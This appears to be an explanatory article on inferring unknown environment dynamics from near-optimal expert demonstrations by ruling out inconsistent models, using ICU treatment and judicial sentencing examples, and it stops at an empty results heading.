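# Learning from expert choices by elimination: how human demonstrations can bound an unknown model

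## What an expert's choice says about the world

Learning from expert choices by elimination is a way to infer how an environment works from the behaviour of an expert, someone who already acts well in it. The analyst assumes that the expert is competent to some stated degree and rules out every model of the environment under which the expert's actions would have been poor. Computer scientists have applied the idea to intensive care, and economists have applied a closely related one to judges' sentencing decisions.

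For example, a clinician might give treatment A to every patient with dangerously low blood pressure and never give treatment B. Of 100 such patients, 70 are stable the next morning. The ward's records provide a fair estimate of what A does but contain no results for B. Most people who read them would still conclude that B is probably no better than A, because a competent clinician had 100 chances to use B and never did.

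That opinion rests on the clinician's choices, while the 70 per cent comes from the outcomes. A demonstration records both, along with the situations the expert met. The outcomes in this ward are good evidence about A whoever was prescribing, and they would be equally useful if a student had given everyone A out of habit. The choice of A over B is evidence about B only if the clinician had some idea of what B does and wanted the patients to recover.

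More records of the same kind will not fill the gap. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the econometrician Manski (2026) separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample. He shows that, for any outcome between 0 and 1, data alone can only narrow a treatment's average result to an interval as wide as the share of people who did not receive the treatment. In the ward, everyone received A and no one received B, so the recovery rate under B could be anything from 0 to 1, however many more patients are given A. Manski had already pointed out in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992) that when two models agree wherever there are data and differ elsewhere, researchers can only gather new data where the models differ or argue about which is more plausible. An assumption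 about the expert's competence is part of the argument about plausibility, and it is appealing because people are often willing to accept it.

### States, actions and values

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one built from the records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions of patients with low blood pressure.

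A *state* describes the situation at the moment of decision. Benac and colleagues use 36 possible states, which combine coarse readings of oxygen, blood pressure, consciousness and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). An *action* is one of the expert's options, here no treatment, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), intravenous fluid, or both together. The *dynamics*, written T(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities that action a in state s leads to each next state s′, such as the chance that a patient with low pressure who receives fluid has normal pressure at the next reading. The *reward* is a number for how good a state or action is. Benac and colleagues start from 60 and subtract 10 for each grade of deterioration in oxygen, blood pressure and creatinine, so a patient who is one, one and two grades down scores 20. The *discount factor*, γ, makes later rewards count for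 less; at 0.95, a reward of 20 one step away counts as 19 now. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A simple example is always giving fluid when mean pressure is below 70 and otherwise giving nothing.

The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For the ward, suppose a stable morning earns a reward of 10, any other morning earns 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the process ends that morning. If the true success rate of A is 0.7, its action value is 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. The action value of B is 9b, where b is the unknown probability that B stabilises a patient.

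In this notation the line between outcome and choice is easy to draw. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, write the probability of a demonstration as a product over its time steps:

P(demonstration) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The T factors hold the outcomes and the π factors hold the choices. Ordinary model fitting counts how often each next state followed each action, which maximizes the T factors and ignores the π factors. This would lose nothing if the policy were unrelated to the dynamics, but an expert gives fluid because of what fluid does. The π factors therefore also carry information about T, including information about actions that nobody in the record took. Strictly, this is information about what the expert *believes* those actions would do. Herman and colleagues treat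 the believed and real dynamics as separate unknowns, and linking the two requires assuming that the expert is competent.

In the intensive-care records, a model fitted by counting alone can badly misjudge a treatment. In one of the 36 states (oxygen and blood pressure each one grade down, creatinine two), the clinicians never gave fluid on its own, so there are no outcomes to count. With the customary small constant added to every count to avoid zeros, the fitted model assigns all 36 next states the same probability, a little under 3 per cent each. The patient's present state has a reward of 20, while the average over all 36 states is 35. The model therefore predicts a marked improvement from a treatment that the clinicians consistently passed over, simply because the patient is sicker than average and there are no data on what the treatment does in that state.

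### Ruling models out

Elimination uses the choices directly. The analyst starts with every candidate model, works out for each one how good the available actions would be if that model were true, and discards the candidate if the expert's recorded actions would have been bad ones. Whatever survives is the *feasible set*: all the models that the expert's choices have not ruled out. (The exact inequality that a survivor must satisfy comes in the next section.)

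In the ward, suppose there are eleven candidates for b, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The outcomes eliminate none of them. The clinician's choice eliminates 0.8, 0.9 and 1, leaving eight, because under any of those three values B would have been worth at least 7.2, compared with 6.3 for A.

The choice excludes little, and only in one direction. B cannot be better than A, but it may be exactly as good or useless. How much the choice excludes also depends on how well A worked. If only 20 of the 100 patients had been stable in the morning, sticking with A would have eliminated eight of the eleven candidates and left 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A competent clinician who sticks with a treatment that mostly fails must have a very poor alternative. But a clinician who does this may not be competent, so the choices that eliminate the most candidates tend to be those where the assumption of competence is easiest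 to doubt.

Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*, drew candidate dynamics at random from a distribution fitted to the counts and kept only those in which the actions the expert never took were worse by a set margin. The term "feasible set" is common in work where the unknown is the expert's goal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines it as the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimising. Econometricians call the same kind of object the identification region. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces* (2024) describes the feasible set as a "hard" classification, which accepts the rewards that make the expert exactly optimal and rejects all others, even those that come close.

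When the dynamics are known and the reward is not, the set of rewards consistent with the expert's choices is a polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) explains. Any average of two rewards in the set is therefore also in the set. A set of dynamics consistent with the expert's choices can have dents, as in a small example that Benac and colleagues plot, so the average of two models in it can be a model that the expert's choices rule out.

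A case from criminal justice shows most clearly how much this approach can achieve on real data and how much it depends on the assumption about the expert. Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, works through Manski and Nagin's figures on 13,197 juvenile offenders in Utah between 1970 and 1974. Judges sent 11 per cent of them to residential treatment. Within two years, 77 per cent of this group had offended again, compared with 59 per cent of the rest. The unknown is the effect of residential treatment, defined as the reoffending rate if everyone received it minus the rate if nobody did.

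From outcomes alone, the difference lies somewhere between −0.56 and 0.44. Such an interval always has a width of one and includes zero, so outcomes alone cannot show whether the treatment helps or harms. Now assume that the judges were competent, meaning that they gave each offender whichever sentence made reoffending less likely. The 89 per cent who stayed out of residential treatment would then have done no better in it. The treatment can have helped only the 11 per cent who received it, and 77 per cent of those reoffended anyway. At best, therefore, it prevented reoffending in 23 per cent of 11 per cent of cases, or about 2.5 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the possible harm is at most about 36 points. The assumption narrows the interval from 100 points to about 39 and rules out nearly all of the possible benefit.

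The result reverses if we assume instead that judges sent the highest-risk offenders to residential treatment whatever its effect, perhaps so as not to look soft. Tabarrok calls this the skimming model. For offenders with two or more earlier referrals, the assumption of competence gives a range from −0.04 to 0.13, which leaves almost no room for benefit, while skimming gives −0.65 to 0.02, which leaves almost no room for harm. Tabarrok concludes that the results follow much more from the assumptions about how judges assign treatment than from the data. That seems right, and it applies to clinicians and every other kind of expert. It is an instance of Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

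### What can be unknown

An expert's choice depends on the dynamics, the reward and any safety limits (restrictions on behaviour, such as a region to keep out of). The clinician may avoid B because it works less well than A (dynamics), because it has a side effect that the clinician minds more than the analyst does (reward), or because the hospital forbids it (a safety limit). To learn about one of these from a single choice, the analyst must already know the others.

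Each has its own line of research. Benac and colleagues try to learn the dynamics and take the reward as given, arguing that doctors can say what a good result is far more easily than they can predict a body's response to a drug. They concede that the reward may be hard to specify in robotics. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017) instead treats the reward as unknown. It assumes that clinicians approximately maximise each patient's utility, and tries to learn how that utility combines different outcomes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) belongs to the work in which the constraints are unknown.

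| Unknown | What the analyst must already know | What the choice of A over B rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The reward and any safety limits | Dynamics under which B would have served the known goal clearly better | Benac and colleagues: treatment of low blood pressure |
| Reward | The dynamics and any safety limits | Goals that the known results of B would have served clearly better | *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*: how clinicians weigh outcomes |
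| Safety limit | The dynamics and the reward | Limits that forbid A and, if B would have earned more, limits that permit B | *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* |

The requirement in the middle column is hard to meet. The work on composite outcomes assumes that every treatment has at least some minimum probability of use in every kind of patient, so that the records contain results for all of them. The clinician who always gives A violates that assumption. Without results for B, nobody can work out which goal would favour A over B, so a record that helps bound the dynamics may be useless for inferring the reward.

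Some methods do estimate two unknowns together, but they tend to supply the missing knowledge in another way. On a 5-by-5 grid where an agent has to reach a goal square, Benac and colleagues tested a version of their method that learns reward and dynamics jointly. It did about as well as the version given the true reward. However, its prior guess at the reward was 10, the true value, on the goal square and zero everywhere else. The prior therefore gave the method the goal's location but not the penalties for bad squares.

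Ruling out models also differs from copying the expert. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the expert's behaviour, and its simplest form, behaviour cloning, maps states directly to actions without modelling the reward, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Imitation learning aims to replicate the expert and generally not to do better, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). In the ward, a perfect imitator gives everyone A. Suppose a trial shows that a new treatment, C, stabilises 75 per cent of such patients. The imitator still gives A. An analyst with the feasible set knows that A stabilises 70 per cent and B at most 70, and can switch to C without having tried B.

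## From a choice to an inequality

To discard a candidate model, the analyst needs a test that the model can fail. The test comes from comparing action values. Suppose that in state s the expert took action a₁. Suppose also that the expert is near-optimal, meaning that every action they take has a value within some margin ε (epsilon) of the best one available:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₁) ≤ ε

No alternative is worth more than the best action, so for any alternative a₂ it follows that

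Q(s, a₁) ≥ Q(s, a₂) − ε

Each alternative gives one such inequality, and the analyst discards any model that violates one of them. If ε is 0, the expert is optimal, so the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative.

The dynamics enter through the action values. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

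Here V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. When the reward is known, the inequality limits what T can be. Ng and Russell (2000) had earlier solved the opposite problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describing every reward under which a given policy is optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go through their derivation. When the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same for both actions and cancels, so a₁ must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those a₂ leads to.

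### The ward in numbers

In a smaller record from the ward example, ten patients received treatment A (a₁), and seven of them were stable in the morning. No one received treatment B (a₂). The rewards (10 or 0) and the discount factor (0.9) are as before, so the treatments' action values are 9p₁ and 9p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are their chances of success.

If p₁ is exactly 0.7, a₁ is again worth 6.3. Outcomes alone still leave p₂ anywhere from 0 to 1, but an optimal clinician's choice of a₁ caps it at 0.7. If the clinician's choice is only within 0.9 of the best, 9p₂ can be as high as 7.2, so p₂ can be as high as 0.8. Each further 0.9 of tolerance ε raises the cap by 0.1, until at ε = 2.7 it reaches 1 and the choice excludes nothing.

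Suppose a₂ also gives an immediate reward of 1, perhaps because it spares the patient an uncomfortable night. Its value becomes 1 + 9p₂, so if an optimal clinician still refuses it, p₂ is at most 5.3/9, or about 0.59. The refusal is stronger evidence that p₂ is low because the clinician gives up a certain reward. An immediate penalty of 1 would instead loosen the bound to about 0.81, because the penalty would explain part of the refusal.

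Even after seven successes in ten patients, p₁ could differ substantially from 0.7. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, p₁ now lies between about 0.39 and 0.89 with 95 per cent probability. An optimal clinician's choice implies that p₂ ≤ p₁, so the ceiling on p₂ depends on the true value of p₁. A ceiling of 0.7 is looser than necessary if p₁ is really 0.5, which does little harm. But if p₁ is really 0.85, that ceiling excludes values of p₂ between 0.7 and 0.85 that are consistent with the clinician's choice, and the true value may be among them.

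A cautious analyst could use the top of the interval as the ceiling, which gives 0.89 after ten patients and about 0.78 after 70 successes in 100. A less wasteful method is to draw many pairs of p₁ and p₂ at random and keep those in which p₂ ≤ p₁, so that each draw has its own ceiling. Benac and colleagues apply this method to whole models, which they draw from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one). In the ward, about 6 per cent of the pairs kept have p₂ above 0.7, compared with 30 per cent before the choice. The average p₁ among these pairs also rises slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69, because the clinician's preference for a₁ is evidence that a₁ works. More patients reduce the sampling error but not the slack that ε adds.

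### What counts as competent

This depends on what "competent" means. Researchers use several definitions, and the strictest is full optimality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an optimal policy as one that gives positive probability only to actions with the highest value. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, write this as two conditions. Every action the expert takes has the best value available in that state, and every action the expert never takes has at most that value.

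The words "at most" allow ties. A clinician who always chooses optimally may still only ever prescribe one of two equally good drugs. To conclude that the unused drug is strictly worse, the analyst must assume that the expert uses every optimal action at least some of the time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this property being "maximally supportive".

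Near-optimality allows mistakes up to a margin, which can apply to each action or to the whole policy. Benac and colleagues apply it to each action, as in the inequality above. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes a version that applies it to the whole policy, so that the expert's expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most t. The two versions are equivalent for a single decision but can differ greatly over a long series. An expert who loses up to ε at every step can lose up to ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is ten times ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9. An expert whose total loss stays within t may still choose very badly in a rarely visited state, so we can learn little about such states from a margin on the total.

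Another definition starts from a set of acceptable actions. Benac and colleagues argue that clinicians often prescribe from a family of drugs with similar, reasonably good effects without ranking them, and avoid poor treatments, also without ranking them. Their expert takes an action with positive probability if and only if its value is within ε of the best. In their 2023 paper, they also assume that the expert is equally likely to choose any acceptable action.

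The remaining definitions make better actions more probable without making any action impossible. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. The coefficient β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. When β is zero, the expert chooses at random, and as β grows, the expert's choices approach optimality. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the choices as multiplying β by ten.

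*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced *maximum causal entropy*, which uses the same formula with a different action value. Boltzmann rationality calculates an action's value as if the expert will choose perfectly afterwards, whereas maximum causal entropy assumes that later choices will be noisy too and adds a bonus for states that offer several good options. With β = 1, a state with two options worth 6.3 each has value 6.3 + ln 2, or about 6.99. Skalse and Abate defend this as a model of people with limited attention. A traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because a missed connection would cause a long delay. The ward example has only one decision, so the two formulas agree.

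### Two opposite uses of epsilon

In the basic inequality, ε is a tolerance for mistakes, and a larger ε weakens the bound. Benac and colleagues also use ε as a gap. They require every action the expert never takes to be worse than every action the expert does take by *at least* ε:

Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂) ≥ ε

With ε = 0.9, the value of a₂ is at most 5.4, so p₂ is at most 0.6. A larger ε now tightens the bound.

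| ε | Highest p₂ if the expert may err by up to ε | Highest p₂ if unused actions are worse by at least ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2.7 | 1 (nothing excluded) | 0.4 |

The gap follows partly from the definition of the expert. If clinicians use every treatment within ε of the best, then any treatment they never use must be more than ε below the best. That is all the rule requires when they use only one treatment, but when they use several, the gap must hold below each of them. Suppose ε is 0.9, and clinicians use treatments worth 6.3 and 5.5 but never use one worth 5.0. Their choices fit the definition, since 5.0 is more than 0.9 below 6.3. But 5.0 is only 0.5 below 5.5, so the rule would reject the true model. Benac and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the true dynamics always leave the required gap.

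Under this strong assumption, a treatment's absence from the records counts as evidence that it is clearly inferior, even though the hospital may have stocked only one of two equivalent drugs. If a₂ actually worked 70 per cent of the time, the tolerance rule would keep the true model at any ε, while the gap rule would discard it at any ε above zero.

For the intensive-care records, Benac and colleagues chose ε = 5 by testing how often policies learned with different values picked the best or an acceptable action on held-out data. They report similar performance with 10 and 15, which is reassuring about the policy. But nobody knows the true action values in a hospital, so the test measures agreement with the clinicians, not whether the treatments they avoided really were at least 5 worse.

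The effect of ε on the whole feasible set is harder to predict, because ε also affects which actions count as acceptable. In the simulated grid, where Benac and colleagues could set the expert's behaviour, raising ε from 0.3 to 3 increased the share of states with several acceptable actions from about 20 to about 40 per cent. The gap rule therefore applied to fewer actions, though it constrained each more tightly. Actions the expert uses must also lie within ε of one another, a requirement that loosens as ε grows.

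Such a closeness requirement can provide a lower bound on p₂, which the ward example has lacked so far. Suppose an optimal clinician always gives a₁. A colleague elsewhere, whose results nobody recorded, always gives a₂, and the analyst knows that this colleague's choices are within 1.8 of the best. Then 6.3 − 9p₂ is at most 1.8, so p₂ is at least 0.5, and the two clinicians' choices together place it between 0.5 and 0.7. Poiani and colleagues established the corresponding result for unknown rewards. A suboptimal expert adds information only by choosing differently from the optimal one, and adds the most when their choices are known to be close to the best.

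### Hard and soft constraints

The inequalities above are hard constraints, so the analyst discards any model that violates them. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy give soft constraints, which make a model less probable when it explains a choice badly but never rule it out. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses expert actions in this way to derive a probability distribution over rewards.

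If p₂ = 0.8 in the ward and β = 1, the alternative is worth 7.2 and the chosen treatment 6.3, so the clinician gives a₁ with probability 1/(1 + e^0.9), or 0.29. An optimal expert would never make that choice, so the hard constraint removes the model, while the soft constraint keeps it with less weight. If p₂ were 0.6, the probability of the same choice would be 0.71, so observing the choice once multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.6 by about 0.4. If all values of p₂ are equally likely at first, that observation lowers the probability that p₂ exceeds 0.7 from 30 to 10 per cent.

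Now suppose that a₂ really works 90 per cent of the time and a hurried clinician gives a₁ once by mistake. The hard constraint for an optimal expert discards the true model. No later record can restore it because, as Lazzati and Metelli explain, several pieces of feedback combine by intersection, so a model must satisfy all of them. Under the soft constraint, the true model assigns the mistake a probability of 0.14. The mistake counts against the model, but later uses of a₂ can offset it.

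Now suppose the slip goes in the other direction, and a clinician gives a₁ 999 times and a₂ once by accident. Under full optimality both actions must have the same value, so p₂ has to be 0.7. With ε = 0.9, either rule puts p₂ between 0.6 and 0.8. If a₂ is in fact useless, all of these constraints exclude the true value of p₂. Benac and colleagues guard against this by counting an action as acceptable only if clinicians took it in at least 5 per cent of the recorded visits to that state. This filter removes one slip in a thousand visits, but a single slip passes it in a state with 20 visits or fewer. One slip in a thousand hardly affects the soft constraint with β = 1, because under that constraint the clinician would give even a worthless a₂ about twice in a thousand choices.

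After a thousand consistent choices, the contrast is reversed. If p₁ is known exactly, the hard constraint gives the same bound as it did after one choice, since intersecting a set with itself changes nothing. Under the soft constraint, each further choice adds evidence that p₂ is low. If p₂ were 0.2, the chance that a clinician with β = 1 would avoid a₂ a thousand times in a row would be about 1 in 60,000. Even if p₂ were 0, the chance would be only 16 per cent. The analyst would conclude, without any record of a₂ being tried, that it almost never works.

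That conclusion depends on the assumed β as much as on the clinician's choices. If β is 10 instead, a clinician facing p₂ = 0.6 has an 88 per cent chance of avoiding a₂ a thousand times in a row. With β fixed at 1, the analyst has to attribute great consistency to a large difference in value, when the clinician may just be careful or following a protocol. Skalse and colleagues found a related result for comparisons between two courses of action: with unlimited data, comparisons with Boltzmann noise reveal how far apart the options are, while error-free comparisons reveal only their order. They warn that the extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

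Neither strict nor soft constraints are always safer. Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy attempts to hover. The unknown was the cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) that the pilot was trying to minimise. A rival method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, did badly because no such function existed. The controller based on maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations. This result favours soft constraints, because real experts make mistakes and a strict test can then leave no good candidate.

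The intensive-care records show the opposite danger. In the state where clinicians never gave fluid alone, the maximum causal entropy model that Benac and colleagues fitted put all the probability for that treatment on a single next state. They call this unrealistic because physiology is complex and much data is missing. The ward example suggests a reason. Each consistent choice is more likely the worse a₂ is, so the best-fitting value of p₂ is 0 however many such choices are observed. Keeping a distribution over p₂ reduces this problem when there are few choices, but not when there are many. For treatments that nobody tried, the hard inequality seems easier to defend because it claims less, provided that the analyst has dealt with slips first.

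### Decisions over several steps

In the ward example, the inequality 9p₂ ≤ 9p₁ + ε is linear because each unknown is multiplied only by a fixed number. Computers solve problems with linear constraints efficiently. The inequality stops being linear when the value of the next state also depends on the dynamics.

Suppose a₂ works in two stages. With probability x, it brings the patient by morning to an intermediate condition that no patient in the record was in. From there, the patient is stable the following morning with probability y. The goal is now two steps away, so a₂ is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 × xy, or 8.1xy. If an optimal clinician prefers a₁, then 8.1xy ≤ 6.3. The models x = 1, y = 0.77 and x = 0.77, y = 1 both satisfy this inequality, since each makes a₂ worth 6.24. Their average, x = y = 0.885, makes a₂ worth 6.34 and violates it. Products of unknowns, like xy, are one way the feasible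 set becomes non-convex.

The formula becomes more complicated when the patient can return to the same state. If the clinician can repeat a₁ every morning until the patient is stable, its value V satisfies V = 0.9 × (10p₁ + (1 − p₁)V). Solving for V gives 9p₁/(0.1 + 0.9p₁), which has the unknown p₁ in both the numerator and the denominator. With many states, the same calculation requires a matrix inverse, V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π, where T_π and R_π are the dynamics and rewards under the policy π, and I is the identity matrix. Benac and colleagues attribute the dents in their example mainly to this inverse. The best policy can also change as T changes, so different formulas for V apply in different parts of the set.

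The inequality is easier to use if the expert is fully optimal. The value of every state the expert visits then depends only on the effects of the expert's own actions, whose outcomes are recorded, so the analyst can estimate V from the records and hold it fixed. If the untried actions lead only to states the expert also visited, their dynamics then enter the inequality linearly. Benac and colleagues took this approach in 2023, reasoning that the records were adequate for estimating V. If the expert sometimes takes inferior actions, holding V fixed is only an approximation, and a model can satisfy the linear inequality but violate the full one. They dealt with this by adjusting the margins by trial and error. Their 2026 method instead checks the full inequality after each fit and adds linear constraints until the model satisfies it.

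## Bounding unknown dynamics from near-optimal demonstrations

Benac and colleagues call their method *inverse transition learning*. The analyst knows the reward and infers the dynamics, or transitions, which reverses the usual setup in inverse reinforcement learning. The method produces either a single model or a large sample of models, and the expert's recorded actions are good choices under each one.

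Other researchers had already learned dynamics from choices. According to Herman and colleagues, Golub, Chase and Yu showed in 2013 that knowing the demonstrator's reward lets an analyst estimate the dynamics more accurately. Herman and colleagues then estimated the reward and the dynamics together, using a soft constraint. Benac and colleagues later used a version of this method that was given the true reward as the main comparison in their experiments.

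### The earlier soft-constraint method

Herman and colleagues assume that the expert follows maximum causal entropy. Their program starts with dynamics based on counts and a random guess at the reward. It uses these to calculate the action values and the probability of each recorded choice. It then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the whole record, adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. Parameters for common actions affect the probability of both the recorded outcomes and the choices, but an untried action has no recorded outcomes, so the method can learn about its parameters only through their effect on the choices.

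Herman and colleagues tested the joint method on a simulated traveller crossing a grid laid over a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the traveller had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer but more reliable routes. The joint method recovered the dynamics more accurately than counting did, and it needed far fewer demonstrations than two other methods to predict the traveller's behaviour well. It still performed better when they transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second map.

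The set-up favoured the method in some ways. All forest squares shared the same dynamics, as did all open squares, so the model had only 45 parameters and a step in one part of the forest gave information about the rest. The traveller also knew the true dynamics and chose by exactly the formula the method assumes.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) kept the joint estimation and added a prior distribution for how accurate the expert's own model of the environment is. *Inverse Transition Learning for Characterizing Near-Optimal Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) proposed a method based on constraints instead. In a second workshop paper that year, Benac and colleagues assumed that the analyst knows the expert's full policy. *Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues,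 2024; published 2026) dropped that assumption and used only the records.

They saw two problems with the soft-constraint approach. Searching by small improvements is slow and can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but far from the best. Even a well-fitted model may also make some of the expert's usual actions look bad, because the approach doesn't rule this out.

### The epsilon-ball

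Benac and colleagues define the *ε-ball* of a state as the set of actions whose value is within ε of the best. The ball depends on the dynamics T, because the action values do. The expert uses the actions that are in the ball under the true dynamics, so the record shows which actions those are without showing what they are worth. A candidate model should put the same actions in the ball. Benac and colleagues enforce this with two kinds of inequality. The first is the gap rule, which makes every action the expert uses worth at least ε more than every action the expert never uses. The second applies to any two actions, a and a″, that the expert uses in the same state:

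|Q(s, a; T) − Q(s, a″; T)| ≤ ε

The intensive-care data include four possible treatments. A state in which clinicians use only one of them gives three inequalities of the first kind, and a state in which they use two gives four of the first kind and one of the second.

Benac and colleagues prove that these inequalities are enough to recover good behaviour, at least for an optimal expert who uses one action in each state. In any model that satisfies the inequalities everywhere, the expert's action has the highest value in every state, assuming the expert's policy is followed afterwards. No single change of action would therefore improve the policy, and a policy that no such change can improve is optimal. Planning in the model therefore gives the same actions as planning in the real world.

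The proof requires a positive ε or a rule that breaks ties in the expert's favour. If ε is zero and the reward depends only on the state, a model in which all treatments have identical effects satisfies every inequality, and planning in that model gives no reason to prefer the expert's choice.

Even with a positive ε, the theorem guarantees only that planning will return the expert's actions, which the analyst already had. Learning the dynamics is useful for what it adds, such as sensible actions in states the expert never visited or under a new reward.

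### Fitting one model

The program starts with smoothed counts. If N(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s led to s′, the estimate is

T₀(s′ | s, a) = (N(s, a, s′) + δ) / Σ (N(s, a, x) + δ)

where the sum runs over all possible next states x. Benac and colleagues set δ to 0.001. An action with no records therefore leads to every state with equal probability.

Next the program needs a policy. In each visited state it gives equal probability to every action that appears in the record. In unvisited states it starts by treating all actions alike. With this policy and T₀ it calculates the value V of every state and holds those values fixed, so that each inequality becomes linear in T. The first kind, for example, becomes

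R(s, a) − R(s, a′) + γ × Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a′)] × V(s′) ≥ ε

The program then searches the models that satisfy all the linear inequalities for the one closest to T₀, the estimate from the counts. It measures distance by the sum of N(s, a, s′) × [T(s′ | s, a) − T₀(s′ | s, a)]², so changing a probability backed by many observations increases the sum more than making the same change to one backed by few. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably.

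Since the new model has different state values, it may still violate the original inequalities. If it does, the program recalculates V, assumes the best action under the new model in each unvisited state, and adds new linear inequalities to the old ones. It then solves the problem again and repeats these steps until the model satisfies the original inequalities in every visited state.

Adding a third treatment, a₃, to the ward example shows how the fit changes the numbers. Suppose clinicians gave a₁ to ten patients, seven of whom were stable in the morning, and a₃ to another ten, four of whom were stable. They never gave a₂. Let ε be 0.9, which corresponds to 10 percentage points of success.

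| Treatment | Stable mornings | Success rate from counts | After the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| a₃ | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | never given | 0.5 | 0.4 at most |

The clinicians use both a₁ and a₃, so their success rates can differ by no more than 0.1. With equal numbers of patients, the best fit closes the gap by moving each rate by 0.1. In effect, this treats part of the difference in results as luck, because competent clinicians would not keep using a treatment that was 30 points worse. If a₃ had only ten patients and a₁ had a hundred, nearly all the adjustment would be to a₃'s rate. The success rate of the untried a₂ must then be at least 0.1 below that of a₃.

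The objective does not determine the rate for a₂, because its counts are all zero and every rate from 0 to 0.4 fits equally well. If the smoothing constant also enters the weights, the fitted rate is 0.4, the edge of the feasible set nearest to the smoothed counts. A single fitted model would then make the untried treatment look about as good as the inequalities allow, which is a poor summary of a range that goes down to zero.

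Keeping the old linear inequalities can also exclude dynamics that satisfy the original nonlinear constraints, because each set of inequalities uses state values from an earlier, less accurate model. The final model passes the test, but the inequalities may have excluded a better-fitting model that would also have passed.

### Sampling many models

The Bayesian version replaces the single model with many models that all satisfy the constraints. It starts with the Dirichlet distribution based on the counts and restricts it to the feasible set.

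The obvious way to do this is rejection sampling, which draws whole models at random and discards those that violate any constraint. Benac and colleagues found that it discarded nearly all of them. This is unsurprising, because a model must satisfy every constraint. If a random model had an even chance of satisfying each of 60 independent constraints, only about one in 10¹⁸ would satisfy them all.

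The 2023 method avoided this by holding the state values fixed, which let Benac and colleagues check each state and action separately and redraw only the part that failed. With 60 constraints that each had a 50% chance of being met, this would take about 120 draws. It no longer works when the state values depend on the whole model, because changing one part can then break a constraint in another.

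The later version uses *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which generates samples by simulating a moving particle whose position represents the current model. The program gives the particle a random momentum and moves it in small steps, while a force pulls it towards models that are more probable given the counts. Its final position becomes the next sample. Because probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to one, the program first converts them into unrestricted numbers and converts them back whenever it checks a constraint.

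When a step breaks a constraint, the particle bounces, as a ball does off a wall. If m is the momentum and n is a direction of length one at right angles to the wall, the new momentum is

m − 2(m · n)n

In the ward with only a₁ and a₂, and with ε = 0.9, the wall is the line p₂ = p₁ − 0.1. Ignoring the change of coordinates, suppose the particle is moving towards higher p₂, with momentum (0, 1). The direction perpendicular to the wall is (1, −1)/√2, so the momentum after the bounce is (1, 0). The particle now moves towards higher p₁, which allows p₂ to rise later.

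Bouncing the particle off a wall requires only the wall's slope near the point of contact, so the feasible set can have dents. The particle starts at the fitted model, which already satisfies the constraints, and the program rejects any path that ends outside the set. Benac and colleagues report rejection rates of 20 to 60 per cent. But the feasible set might also consist of separate pieces, and a particle that starts in one piece may never reach the others. The sample would then understate the range of models that the expert's choices allow.

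### Results in simulated worlds

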